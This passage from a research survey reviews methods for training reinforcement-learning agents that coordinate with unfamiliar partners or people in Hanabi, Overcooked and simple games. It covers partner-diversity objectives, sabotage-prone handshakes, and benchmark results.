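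In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested whether people liked their partners. They had 241 people play four games with each of two agents and rate them. Of the agents in the study, the Other-Play agent had the highest average score with unrelated AI agents (16.4), but people rated it about as low as a rule-based program. Off-belief agents were among the best rated. Players could also press a button to mark a move as questionable. When they pressed it after an agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. The Other-Play agent made this mistake relatively often, which may have lowered its ratings.

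Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a shared benchmark so that researchers would not need to recruit people for every comparison. They cloned human play from more than 147,000 games on hanab.live, then improved the clones by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the human style. The resulting proxies stay on the organisers' server, and each registered entrant gets 1,000 games with them. Entrants may train on 3,079 released games. The two-player results were as follows:

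| Agent | Human data in training | Mean score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a human clone | Released games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Human clone | Released games | 2.12 |

One Hanabi test compared two approaches to cooperation with strangers: training with varied partners and removing arbitrary conventions. Fictitious Co-Play, which trained with 144 saved partners from 36 runs, improved on self-play but scored seven points below off-belief learning, which removes conventions. However, this result comes from a single trained agent whose partners were ordinary self-play agents. Other methods, such as ADVERSITY, produce skilled Hanabi partners with deliberately different conventions. Removing conventions doesn't always give better results either, since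 Other-Play did no better than Fictitious Co-Play. Other-Play's median score was 19, so its low mean reflects many very bad games.

An agent trained with plentiful human data also outscored off-belief learning. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best response to a clone made from the full private dataset, and it scored 22.59 with the proxies, close to the 22.76 that the proxies average with themselves. The proxies are only stand-ins for people, and the researchers left testing them directly with people to future work.

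Human experts also find it hard to play with unfamiliar partners. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents built with human data outscored experts who each had more than 500 hours of play when both were paired with a mixed pool of people. The experts scored clearly higher than the agents when paired with other experts, whose conventions they presumably knew better. The number of games in each group was small.

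### Recent methods that put conventions back

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes BEACON, a method that combines varied partners with the ideas behind off-belief learning. BEACON sorts recorded Hanabi games into groups by convention and trains a specialist on each group. Players in one group might play a card as soon as they receive a hint, while those in another wait for more evidence. BEACON then trains one agent to respond well to all the specialists and refines it with simulated hands, much as off-belief learning does. Mirakhor reports that BEACON achieved higher cross-play scores than off-belief learning with fewer than 6 billion frames of training, compared with 20 billion or more for off-belief learning. In a preliminary study, BEACON did about as well with people as a leading method that learns entirely from live play.

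Chirra and colleagues added a stricter test of human conventions in November 2026. They used both the proxies from the 2025 challenge and the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community, set to follow the first level of the H-Group conventions:

| Agent | With other runs | With the proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a strong reward for randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
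| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The self-play method in the first row uses randomness to discourage arbitrary choices. Its agents cooperate almost perfectly with one another but very badly with the bot. Off-belief agents do well with the proxies but not with the bot, perhaps because the proxies can adjust to an unexpected move, while the bot plays as if its partner is following the rules.

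The programs that language models wrote did much better with the bot even without instructions. The models had probably read about the conventions before, since they scored between 83% and 89% when Chirra and colleagues tested their recall. A written description of the conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the bot by more than five points but slightly lowered its score with the proxies, which imitate people who mix techniques from well beyond the first level.

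The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the move a language model's program would make. The program supplies a convention that people use, and self-play adds skill. The hybrid scores 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, higher than the 21.05 the bot averages with a copy of itself.

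## Training partners made different on purpose

Separate self-play runs differ only by chance, so together they can still miss some ways of playing. *PopGen* trained populations of four self-play policies in a game where two agents score by meeting at any one of four equally good landmarks. A population covered 2.8 landmarks on average, about what four random picks would give, and in one population all four policies favoured the western landmark. An agent that trains with that population gets very little practice at meeting anywhere else.

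Researchers have tried to close such gaps by rewarding partners for being different from one another. Many of these methods train n partners to maximise something of the form

J(π₁, π₁) + … + J(πₙ, πₙ) + α × D(π₁, …, πₙ),

where J(π, π′) is the expected score when π plays with π′, D is a measure of variety, and α sets how much it counts. The J terms keep each partner competent, because partners that differ only in how they fail would teach an agent little. The hard part is choosing D.

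### Rewarding different behaviour

Andrei Lupu and colleagues proposed trajectory diversity in 2021. A trajectory is the complete record of situations and actions in one game. Let pᵢ be the probability distribution over trajectories when partner i plays with a copy of itself, and p̄ the average of these distributions across the population. Trajectory diversity is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

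D = H(p̄) − (1/n) × [H(p₁) + … + H(pₙ)].

H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. In the passing game, a left-walker and a right-walker are each predictable, so each has an entropy of 0. If the partner is picked at random from the two, their move is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so D is 1 bit. D is 0 for two left-walkers. It is also 0 for two walkers who toss coins, because the formula subtracts the randomness within each partner. In Hanabi, agents trained with such a population did better with new partners than self-play agents did, according to a summary in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026).

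Whole trajectories are awkward to optimise. Rui Zhao and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, warn that the estimates that guide learning could have unbounded variance. They compare partners one situation at a time instead. Their starting point is the partners' average entropy in a situation plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence over all pairs, Σ πᵢ(a) log [πᵢ(a)/πⱼ(a)], which measures how far one partner's choice of actions departs from another's. This divergence is infinite for a left-walker and a right-walker, which could destabilise training, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. They therefore replace the whole expression with the population entropy,

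H(π̄), where π̄(a) = (1/n) × [π₁(a) + … + πₙ(a)].

Zhao and colleagues prove that the population entropy is never larger than the diversity measure it replaces, so a high value guarantees at least that much diversity by the original measure. The population entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, and computing it takes one average instead of a comparison of every pair of partners. In training, a partner that takes action a receives the game's reward plus a bonus of −α log π̄(a), where π̄(a) is the probability of a averaged over the population. The bonus is therefore larger for actions that the population rarely takes. If nine walkers in ten go left, the bonus is about 3.3α for going right and 0.15α for going left, with base-2 logarithms.

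Unlike trajectory diversity, population entropy also rewards randomness within a partner. A partner who always walks left and one who always walks right have a population entropy of 1 bit, but so do two partners who each choose a direction by coin toss, which gives an agent no convention to learn. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Counter Circuit, population entropy rose from 0.988 without the bonus to 1.791 at the two largest weights tried. The maximum is ln 6, or 1.792, because Overcooked has six actions. Five fully predictable partners could reach at most ln 5, or 1.609, so some of the entropy must come from randomness within the partners.

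The next step is to train the final agent with this population. So that a good average does not hide failure with some partners, Zhao and colleagues give the agent more games with those it finds hard. They rank the partners from 1 (the agent's highest score) to n (its lowest) and choose partner i with probability

rankᵢ^β / (rank₁^β + … + rankₙ^β).

With five partners and β = 1, the hardest partner gets a third of the games and the easiest gets a fifteenth. With β = 0, all five get the same share. With a very large β, the agent trains almost entirely with whichever partner is currently hardest, which raises its lowest score with any partner.

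The resulting agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five original kitchens when paired with a model of human play, using a population half the size. Both the entropy bonus and the prioritised sampling contributed. When paired with real people, the agent scored about as well on average as pairs of people did.

### Different movements, same strategy

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two teams of cooks that take different routes through a kitchen but divide the work in the same way. Swapping a cook between the teams leaves the score unchanged, yet a diversity measure based on actions counts the teams as different. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a walking robot, which could produce any number of distinct trajectories by wiggling a finger at different moments.

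Sarkar and colleagues tested the problem in a game called Blind Bandits. Two players each make a series of left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many conventions earn a reward S, and they all work with one another. Only one earns the reward G, and it works with none of the others. A method that rewarded different actions typically filled its population with conventions that earn S.

Their own algorithm, CoMeDi, measures difference by cross-play and adds partners one at a time. For each candidate π, it finds the earlier partner π* with which π scores highest, and trains π to maximise

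J(π, π) − λ × J(π, π*).

The subtraction accounts for the score J(π, π*) that a stranger who plays like π would already get with the most compatible partner in the population. With λ = 1, the expression is how much the new partner would improve that stranger's score. CoMeDi uses the most compatible earlier partner, not the average, because one good match is enough to make a new partner redundant. In Blind Bandits, once the population has a partner that earns S, the objective is S − S = 0 for another of the same kind and G − 0 = G for a partner that earns G. The second partner consistently learned the G convention across ten repetitions.

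### Partners that recognise strangers

A low cross-play score does not prove that two partners have different conventions. Suppose the walkers in the passing game can wave before they choose a side, and the existing partner keeps left and never waves. A new partner could learn to wave, keep left if the other walker waves back, and otherwise go right. It would score 1 with its copy and 0 with the existing partner, just as a partner that always keeps right would. But it keeps left with its copy, which is the existing partner's convention, and goes right only to block walkers that don't wave back.

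Sarkar and colleagues call the identifying signal a handshake. In their kitchen example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place and sabotages the game if the other cook does not pick it up.

Cui and colleagues measured this behaviour in Hanabi. They trained new agents with ordinary self-play in about three quarters of games. In the rest, they paired each new agent with an established one and reversed the reward. In tests with the same established agents, the new agents played cards they knew to be unplayable 1.1 to 2.4 times a game on average, depending on the established agent. Off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves do so about 0.06 times a game. The new agents also sabotaged games with agents they had not trained against, and scored close to zero with almost every partner except themselves.

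Such partners are little use in training. An agent that doesn't know the handshake scores badly whatever else it tries, so it has little to learn from. Prioritised sampling would make this worse by giving the saboteur the largest share of the games.

### Removing the incentive to sabotage

Sabotage after a missed handshake costs nothing in self-play, because two copies never miss it. CoMeDi makes it costly with what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed-play. Each mixed-play game begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment, the new partner starts playing with its own copy for the normal reward, without any notice. A missed handshake may therefore come just before a stretch of ordinary cooperation, and sabotage would lower the score. The full objective is

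J(π, π) − λ × J(π, π*) + μ × M(π, π*),

where M is the expected score after the switch and μ is its weight.

The researchers tried different weights in Balance Beam, a game in which two players on a line of five positions must both move every turn and score by landing on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table shows how the second partner in the population played:

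| Weight of mixed-play | Score with itself | Score with the first partner | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the new partner sometimes stepped off the line to spoil the game, and it gave up some of its own score to signal who it was. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 removed both faults. At a weight of 1, the new partner copied the first partner's moves in about a quarter of games, so the population lost some of its variety.

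Sarkar and colleagues then trained an Overcooked agent both to imitate eight CoMeDi partners and to play with itself, and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Teams served 3.68 dishes on average, compared with 2.48 when the agent's training partners had been trained without mixed-play, 2.08 with a self-play agent, and 3.25 when people played with an expert human. Of the 25 people, 20 followed the first partner's convention, which came from plain self-play, more than any other. But nobody kept to one convention throughout, and the other seven conventions accounted for half of the moments that the researchers could match to a convention.

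Mixed-play does not always prevent sabotage. When Lauffer and colleagues trained CoMeDi partners in Cramped Room, the partners scored 220 with their own copies and 2 with each other, because they blocked the plate dispenser so nobody could finish a dish. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) also found sabotage by CoMeDi partners in a simple movement game. The paper's own method, which simulates new continuations from every real situation, produced less sabotage.

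Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, relies on Hanabi's hidden cards. It extends off-belief learning, which reinterprets a game's earlier moves. At each training step, ADVERSITY randomly picks one of two simulations. Usually it simulates the next moves with a copy of the new agent as partner and the normal reward. Otherwise it assumes that an established agent made all the earlier moves, simulates that agent's reply and reverses the reward. Because both cases can follow the same history, the new agent cannot tell from the history whether sabotage would be rewarded. The chance of a reversed reward starts at 25% and falls to zero at the higher levels of training.

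When the established agent favoured rank hints, ADVERSITY agents learned to mark playable cards with colour hints. They averaged 24.22 points with themselves, 24.09 with agents from other runs of the same procedure, and 1.94 with the established agent. They played cards they knew to be unplayable at most 0.1 times a game. The method was less consistent when the established agent was an off-belief agent, and agents from separate runs averaged only 8.33 points together. It also takes a lot of compute and requires players to take turns and see each other's actions. There is nothing for it to reinterpret in a game with no hidden information, like Overcooked.

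Lauffer and colleagues' method, rational policy gradient, instead requires each partner's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Suppose one walker in the passing game can also lie down across the path, which loses both walkers a point whatever the other does. A partner trained only to lower a left-walker's score will lie down. The constraint rules this out because lying down is never a best response. It still allows going right, which is the best response to a right-walker and gives the left-walker something useful to learn.

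To enforce the constraint, Lauffer and colleagues pair each partner with another agent, called a manipulator. The partner trains mainly to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator trains to make partners clash with one another, which it can do only by playing in ways that change what its partner learns. It calculates how its play will affect the partner's next learning steps, which takes a lot of computation. The developers discard the manipulators after training.

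In a game with many moves, the constraint alone does not rule out handshakes. A partner that plays badly only after a missed handshake is still a best response to one that never misses it. But the method also rewards partners for a small amount of successful play with one another, which should discourage this behavior.

In Cramped Room, partners trained this way scored 240 both with themselves and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen offers very little genuine variety, and that the low cross-play scores of the earlier methods came from sabotage. A rigid agent can still fail there. They found that a self-play agent's score fell from 240 to 4.6 when it was paired with a rational partner that would only walk anticlockwise.

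Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents in the original kitchens fail with strangers largely because they end up in situations they never saw in training. Adding such situations to training reduces the problem. Some of the benefit of varied partners in Overcooked may therefore come from practice in more situations rather than from learning more conventions.

### Covering every best response

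An agent does not need to meet every kind of partner if some of them call for the same response. Suppose it may meet three cooks, with these scores:

| Agent's policy | Cook who brings onions by the left route | Cook who brings onions by the right route | Cook who only serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the soup | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Bring onions | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Do some of each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Serving is the best response to either cook who brings onions, and bringing onions is the best response to the cook who serves. Doing some of each is never best. An agent therefore needs only two responses to the three partners, and it can learn both from a population with one onion cook and one server.

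Rahman, Cui and Stone, in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2024), define a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. They argue that a training population should elicit every policy in the minimum coverage set. An agent trained this way still has to work out which response a new partner needs, and a partner who brings onions by an unfamiliar route may confuse it.

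Penalising cross-play can miss some of these responses. Rahman and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Action 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Each action is the best response to itself, so the minimum coverage set has three policies. Suppose a method trains three partners and subtracts α times every cross-play score. One partner for each action gives 10 + 6 + 6 in self-play and a total of 16 in cross-play, counting each pair in both orders, so the objective is 22 − 16α. One partner for action 1 and two for action 2 give 22 − 12α, which is higher for every positive α. The method would therefore duplicate action 2 instead of finding action 3, which gets moderate scores with every partner.

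The L-BRDiv algorithm trains partners and responses in pairs and replaces the fixed penalty with constraints. Each partner must score at least a small margin higher with its own response than with any other response in the set. Each response must likewise do best with its own partner. The three different actions satisfy these constraints, but two copies of action 2 violate them because they do equally well with each other's responses. The algorithm raises the penalty on a constraint while the policies violate it and lowers the penalty once they satisfy it.

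L-BRDiv found all three actions, while two methods with fixed penalties found only two. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting objects, it found four or five of the six best responses. Agents trained with its partners did better with unfamiliar scripted teammates in three of the four test games and about as well in the fourth. Rahman and colleagues did not try to prevent sabotage, reasoning that a real teammate might behave that way.

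### Partners written by a language model

*PopGen*, from October 2026, uses written descriptions to make partners different. A language model (Gemini 3 Flash) proposes many ways of playing a game, such as specialising in bringing onions to the pot, then picks the best and most distinct. It writes each one as a short program. Another model call checks how often the program follows its description during play, and a stronger model suggests corrections. Writing a program took about eight seconds on average, while training a neural network to follow the same description took about 48 minutes, and the network followed it less faithfully.

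The researchers trained agents with four such programs, using prioritised sampling, in four games:

- In Rendezvous, two agents must meet at one of four landmarks.
- In Level-Based Foraging, they collect food, some of which neither can lift alone.
- In Predator-Prey, an agent can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points, or two can catch a stag together for 2.
- In Overcooked, they share a single large kitchen.

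They tested each agent with four held-out partners per game, which they scripted without a language model. In Predator-Prey, for example, one partner hunts only rabbits and another only stags. In Overcooked, two partners only handle the cooking side and two only serve. The table gives the average score over the four partners, with the score for each agent's worst partner in brackets. All figures are means over five training runs:

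| Training population | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate self-play runs | 1.01 (0.00) | 0.81 (0.71) | 1.21 (1.04) | 63.4 (0.0) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.73) | 1.27 (1.07) | 40.5 (0.0) |
| Maximum entropy | 1.45 (0.62) | 0.72 (0.68) | 1.30 (0.98) | 33.8 (2.3) |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 (1.40) | 0.59 (0.49) | 1.02 (0.64) | 86.3 (11.2) |
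| *PopGen* | 1.70 (1.41) | 0.87 (0.76) | 1.59 (1.33) | 120.9 (31.2) |

*PopGen* has the highest mean in every column, but its worst-partner score in Overcooked is very uncertain. The standard deviation across the five runs was 44.6, larger than the mean of 31.2. Scores cannot be negative, so at least one run must have scored above 80, and the other four averaged less than 19. CoMeDi's runs all scored close to 11, so *PopGen*'s lead is about 20, roughly the same as the standard error of its mean (44.6/√5). The data therefore don't show that *PopGen* is better than CoMeDi with the worst partner in this game. Fictitious Co-Play scored zero in all five runs. At least one *PopGen* run clearly beat that, but another run might not. *PopGen*'s worst-partner lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in Predator-Prey.

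The Overcooked average also depends heavily on one partner, a cook who fills and starts the pot. *PopGen* agents scored 341 with this cook, while CoMeDi agents scored 81. With the two cooks who only serve, CoMeDi agents scored 141 and 112, while *PopGen* agents scored 53 with each.

Fictitious Co-Play was also at a disadvantage. Its population came from four self-play runs, compared with 32 in the study by Strouse and colleagues. Serving soup made up 0% of the recorded actions of every self-play pair that the *PopGen* researchers examined. The *PopGen* researchers have not tested their agents with people.

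### How many partners are enough

*PopGen* also varied the number of distinct partners in Overcooked. The training pool always held eight partners, which were copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight different programs. With one or two programs, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the mean score with each agent's worst partner rose to as much as 39. Average scores improved by 34% when a fourth program was added, then levelled off. This kitchen has only a few jobs to do, so a few well-chosen partners may be enough.

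Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, also found that a larger population can help. In their game, one player picks a row and the other a column of a 50-by-50 table of rewards. With only two training partners, agents from every method they tried did well when paired with themselves and much worse in cross-play. Agents trained with their own method, ScaPT, kept some ability to cooperate with strangers, and their cross-play scores improved markedly with a larger population.

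ScaPT makes large populations practical to train by having all the partners share most of one neural network. Each partner has only a small separate module that chooses its actions. To keep the modules from acting alike, Hui and colleagues try to maximise the mutual information between the action and the module that chose it, which measures how much the action reveals about the module. If all modules are equally likely, this equals the population entropy minus the partners' average entropy. Two walkers that each choose left or right by coin toss therefore score 0, while a pair in which one always walks left and the other always walks right scores 1 bit. In practice, training uses a simpler substitute that makes the other modules less likely to choose an action when one module chooses it.

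### Partners with human limits

Simmons and colleagues vary their partners' abilities instead of their strategies. In their version of the video game Lunar Lander, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. Each simulated partner learns the game under its own limits, drawn from ranges reported in studies of people. The partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds on average to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to act, and then needs a short recovery time. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The partners have the same goal as human players, so the researchers need not invent different rewards to make them vary.

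Simmons and colleagues compared an agent trained with 45 such partners with agents trained by other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play with 15 self-play runs at three levels of skill. In preliminary results from October 2026, the constrained partners played more like people than unconstrained agents did. The agent trained with them matched the best of the others in cross-play, and it was the only one whose performance did not depend on how its training partners were made. The researchers had not yet run their study with people, which they designed to check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in cross-play.

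## When more varied partners did not help

The most varied population does not always train the best partner for strangers. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues compared their Overcooked population with those of four earlier methods. Theirs did more kinds of work in the kitchen, but the agent trained with it cooperated worst with strangers.

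### A population built for variety

The researchers used quality-diversity optimisation, a family of search methods that look for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways, instead of a single best one. They chose three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in the pot. They capped each count at 10 and divided its range into ten, which gives an archive of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

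1. Make new teams of two cooks, either by changing the networks of existing cooks or by exchanging partners between two teams.
2. Let each new team play, and record its score and its three counts.
3. Put the team in the cell that matches its counts if the cell is empty or its current team scores lower.
4. Favour the kinds of network change that improved the archive most.

The search tried 25,000 candidates. Every cook started from the same trained network, and the search altered only the last layer.

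Hedayatian and colleagues measured variety in three ways. The first, skill variance, is the variance of the teams' average scores. The second is the spread of sub-tasks. To calculate it, they treated each team as a point whose coordinates are its counts of various kitchen events, and took the logarithm of the volume the points fill. The third is calculated the same way, but with the team's score as an additional coordinate.

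They trained an agent with each population, using three random seeds, and tested it in six kitchens with partners from a public benchmark, ZSC-Eval. The score with strangers is normalised:

| Training population | Skill variance | Spread of sub-tasks | Spread of sub-tasks and scores | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 0.38 |
| Maximum entropy | 16.97 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 0.47 |
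| Trajectory diversity | 16.24 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 0.46 |
| Random preferences | 14.32 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | 10.72 | 0.24 |

The random-preference partners come from the method that assumes people are biased. That method gives each partner extra rewards or penalties for events such as picking up a dish. The benchmark makes its test partners in much the same way, which probably helped the agent in that row.

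The rank correlation between the spread of sub-tasks and the score with strangers was −0.4, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). It was negative only because of the quality-diversity population. Among the other four populations, the correlation was 0.2, and the one with the widest spread of sub-tasks produced the best agent. So the table shows that one very varied population trained a poor agent, not that variety generally does harm.

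The teams in the quality-diversity population also differed far less in skill than those in the other populations. Strouse and colleagues had found that Fictitious Co-Play makes fewer than half as many deliveries with a human-like partner when its population contains only fully trained cooks. The quality-diversity population's uniform skill may therefore have outweighed the benefit of its varied work. The wide spread in its sub-task counts is unsurprising, because the search was designed to spread three of them.

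### Changing partners halfway through

Hedayatian and colleagues think that the agent never learned to model its partners. The ability to work out what others believe, want or intend is called theory of mind, and an agent with a memory might acquire some of it without being told to. To look for it, they paired the agent with one training partner for the first half of a game and another for the second half. If Jᵢᵢ is the score when partner i stays and Jᵢⱼ the score when partner j takes over, the measure is the average of

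Δᵢⱼ = Jᵢᵢ − Jᵢⱼ.

An agent that has formed expectations about the first partner should do worse after the change.

In the ten-round passing game, an agent that always keeps left gains 5 points when a right-walker is replaced by a left-walker and loses 5 in the opposite case, so its average Δ is 0. An agent that guesses and then copies its partner's last side averages 9.5 if the partner stays and 8.5 if one who keeps to the other side takes over, so its Δ is 1. An agent that switches sides only after two misses in a row averages 9 with the same partner and 7 with a change, so its Δ is 2, even though it is a worse partner than the copying agent. The measure can identify an agent that ignores its partner, but a higher value may only mean that the agent is slow to adapt.

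The state of the kitchen can also affect Δ. If the first cook leaves onions on a counter that the second never uses, the score may fall even though the agent has inferred nothing. If the second cook serves soup that the first prepared, the score may rise.

The random-preference agent lost an average of 32.8 points, compared with 11.8 for Fictitious Co-Play, 9.8 for maximum entropy and 6.6 for trajectory diversity. The quality-diversity agent gained 8.6 points from the change. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that its policy did not depend on its partner.

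Across the five populations, the rank correlation between the measure and the score with strangers was 0.7. Two random orderings of five items agree at least that well about 12% of the time, and without the quality-diversity population the correlation falls to 0.4. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers also did not vary how well an agent models its partners while keeping the population the same, so they cannot say whether better modelling caused the better scores.

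### Partners that call for different responses

Counting what cooks do may also be the wrong way to measure variety, because partners who behave differently may still require the same response. The minimum coverage sets of Rahman and colleagues are based on this idea. An earlier paper, *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022), gives an example from a game in which teammates earn rewards at certain locations. One existing method produced partners with only superficial differences. The paper's own method produced partners that, between them, headed for every rewarding location, and agents trained with these partners scored higher with unfamiliar teammates.

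*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Hedayatian and colleagues used, applies the same idea to the choice of test partners. It uses up to 194 candidate partners, trained with different preferences, and an approximate best response trained for each. It summarises each best response as a list of event counts, θ, and builds a table K with entries Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ. The diversity of a set of partners is the determinant of K. For example, if the lists count onions potted and soups served, two best responses with counts (3, 0) and (0, 3) give a determinant of 81, (3, 0) and (3, 1) give 9, and two identical lists give 0. Adding a partner that calls for the same best response as another therefore reduces the set's diversity to zero, however differently the two partners behave.

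To check the benchmark against people, Wang and colleagues had 145 participants play with seven agents in two kitchens. They compared how people and artificial partners ranked five of the training methods by score. Rankings from the benchmark's partners correlated with the human rankings at 0.9 and 1.0 in the two kitchens. The correlations were 0.9 and 0.6 for a clone of human play, and 0.7 and 0.1 for ordinary self-play partners. The quality-diversity agent's poor result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the test partners, although two kitchens and five methods are a small sample.

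Wang and colleagues also trained most methods with populations of 12, 24 and 36. Larger populations generally did better, but the gain was clear only in kitchens with several recipes, where cooks have more to coordinate. Fictitious Co-Play did not improve between 24 and 36 partners. The researchers think that a larger population helps only if it is also more diverse, and that Fictitious Co-Play has no mechanism to ensure this, but they did not vary size and diversity separately. *PopGen* came closer to separating the two by keeping pool size fixed, and it found that more distinct partners did help.

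Partner variety can be measured by predictability as well as by best responses. In *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues train an observer network to predict each partner's next action and intention, and score the partner by how accurate the predictions are. An agent that meets only predictable partners may pick up rigid habits, while one that meets only random partners may learn to do everything alone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore keep partners at many levels of predictability, favouring those from later in training. In Overcooked, their agents cooperated better with new partners than did agents trained with other kinds of variety.

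### Games in which partners matter less

In some games, it makes little difference whom an agent has trained with. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games. They measured variety by expected action variation, roughly the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population act differently in the same situation. It rose with population size in every game, but performance did not:

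| Game | What the players do | Effect of a larger population on performance |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Six players pick apples, which stop growing back if the players take too many | None found (p = 1.0) |
| Traffic Navigation | Eight players head for their own goals and lose points for collisions | None found (p = 1.0) |
| Overcooked | Two players cook together | Higher reward (p = 0.008) |
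| Capture the Flag | Two teams of two compete | Higher skill rating |

The Overcooked comparison used 20 training runs for each population size, but the first two games used only five, so small effects could have gone unnoticed there. Still, the differences between population sizes in those two games were smaller than chance would usually produce. In Capture the Flag, most of the benefit came from the first increases in population size. The rating rose from 751 for one agent to 936 for two, which corresponds to winning about 74% of matches against the single-agent population. Going from eight agents to sixteen raised it from 1,123 to 1,145, which corresponds to winning about 53% of matches against the eight-agent population. McKee and colleagues caution that their measure counts different actions as variety even when they lead to the same outcome.

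Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict when varied partners are worth their cost. A self-driving car, they point out, has more need of them at a roundabout than on a motorway, where cars mostly keep to their lanes. Their measure, the level of influence, is the mutual information between the agent's reward R and its partner's policy θ, given the agent's own policy φ:

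I(R; θ | φ) = the average of D(P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose an agent always keeps left in the one-round passing game, and half its partners keep left and half keep right. The partner's policy then settles whether the agent scores 1 or 0, and the level of influence is 1 bit. On a path so wide that nobody ever collides, it is 0.

Chen and colleagues tested the measure in four two-player games, each on four maps. They compared self-play with populations of three and five agents that trained together. The benefit of a population varied widely. Agents from populations of five earned 29% more than self-play agents in Prisoner's Dilemma on a medium-sized map, but only 0.3% more in Chicken on a map with obstacles.

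Within each game, the benefit tended to be larger on maps with a higher level of influence. The researchers then used the measure to divide a fixed training budget among the maps, giving larger populations to those where it was high. They report a significant advantage over an equal split in every game except Prisoner's Dilemma. But their average appears to count every trained agent once, so a map with five agents weighs five times as much as a map with one. The last two columns below use their results for each map but weight the maps equally, with self-play at 1:

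| Game | Correlation between influence and benefit | Equal split | Split by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.99 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Pure Coordination | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.94 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

By this calculation, most of the advantage disappears. Estimating the level of influence also took 8% to 25% more training on top of the budget. The correlations are high, but only the one for Chicken is significant at the usual level, because with only four maps a correlation must exceed 0.95. All the test partners came from different stages of a single self-play run.

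Another, more basic limit is that the measure captures how much the partner affects the agent's reward, but not how much the agent could gain by adapting. If the partner alone decides whether both players receive a reward, influence is high but the agent has nothing to learn.

### One compromise for every partner

An agent may also fail to benefit from a good population of partners. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that an agent trained with many partners tends to settle on one compromise policy that works tolerably with all of them. Such a policy is easier to find than an adaptive one, which requires several strategies and a memory of what the partner has done.

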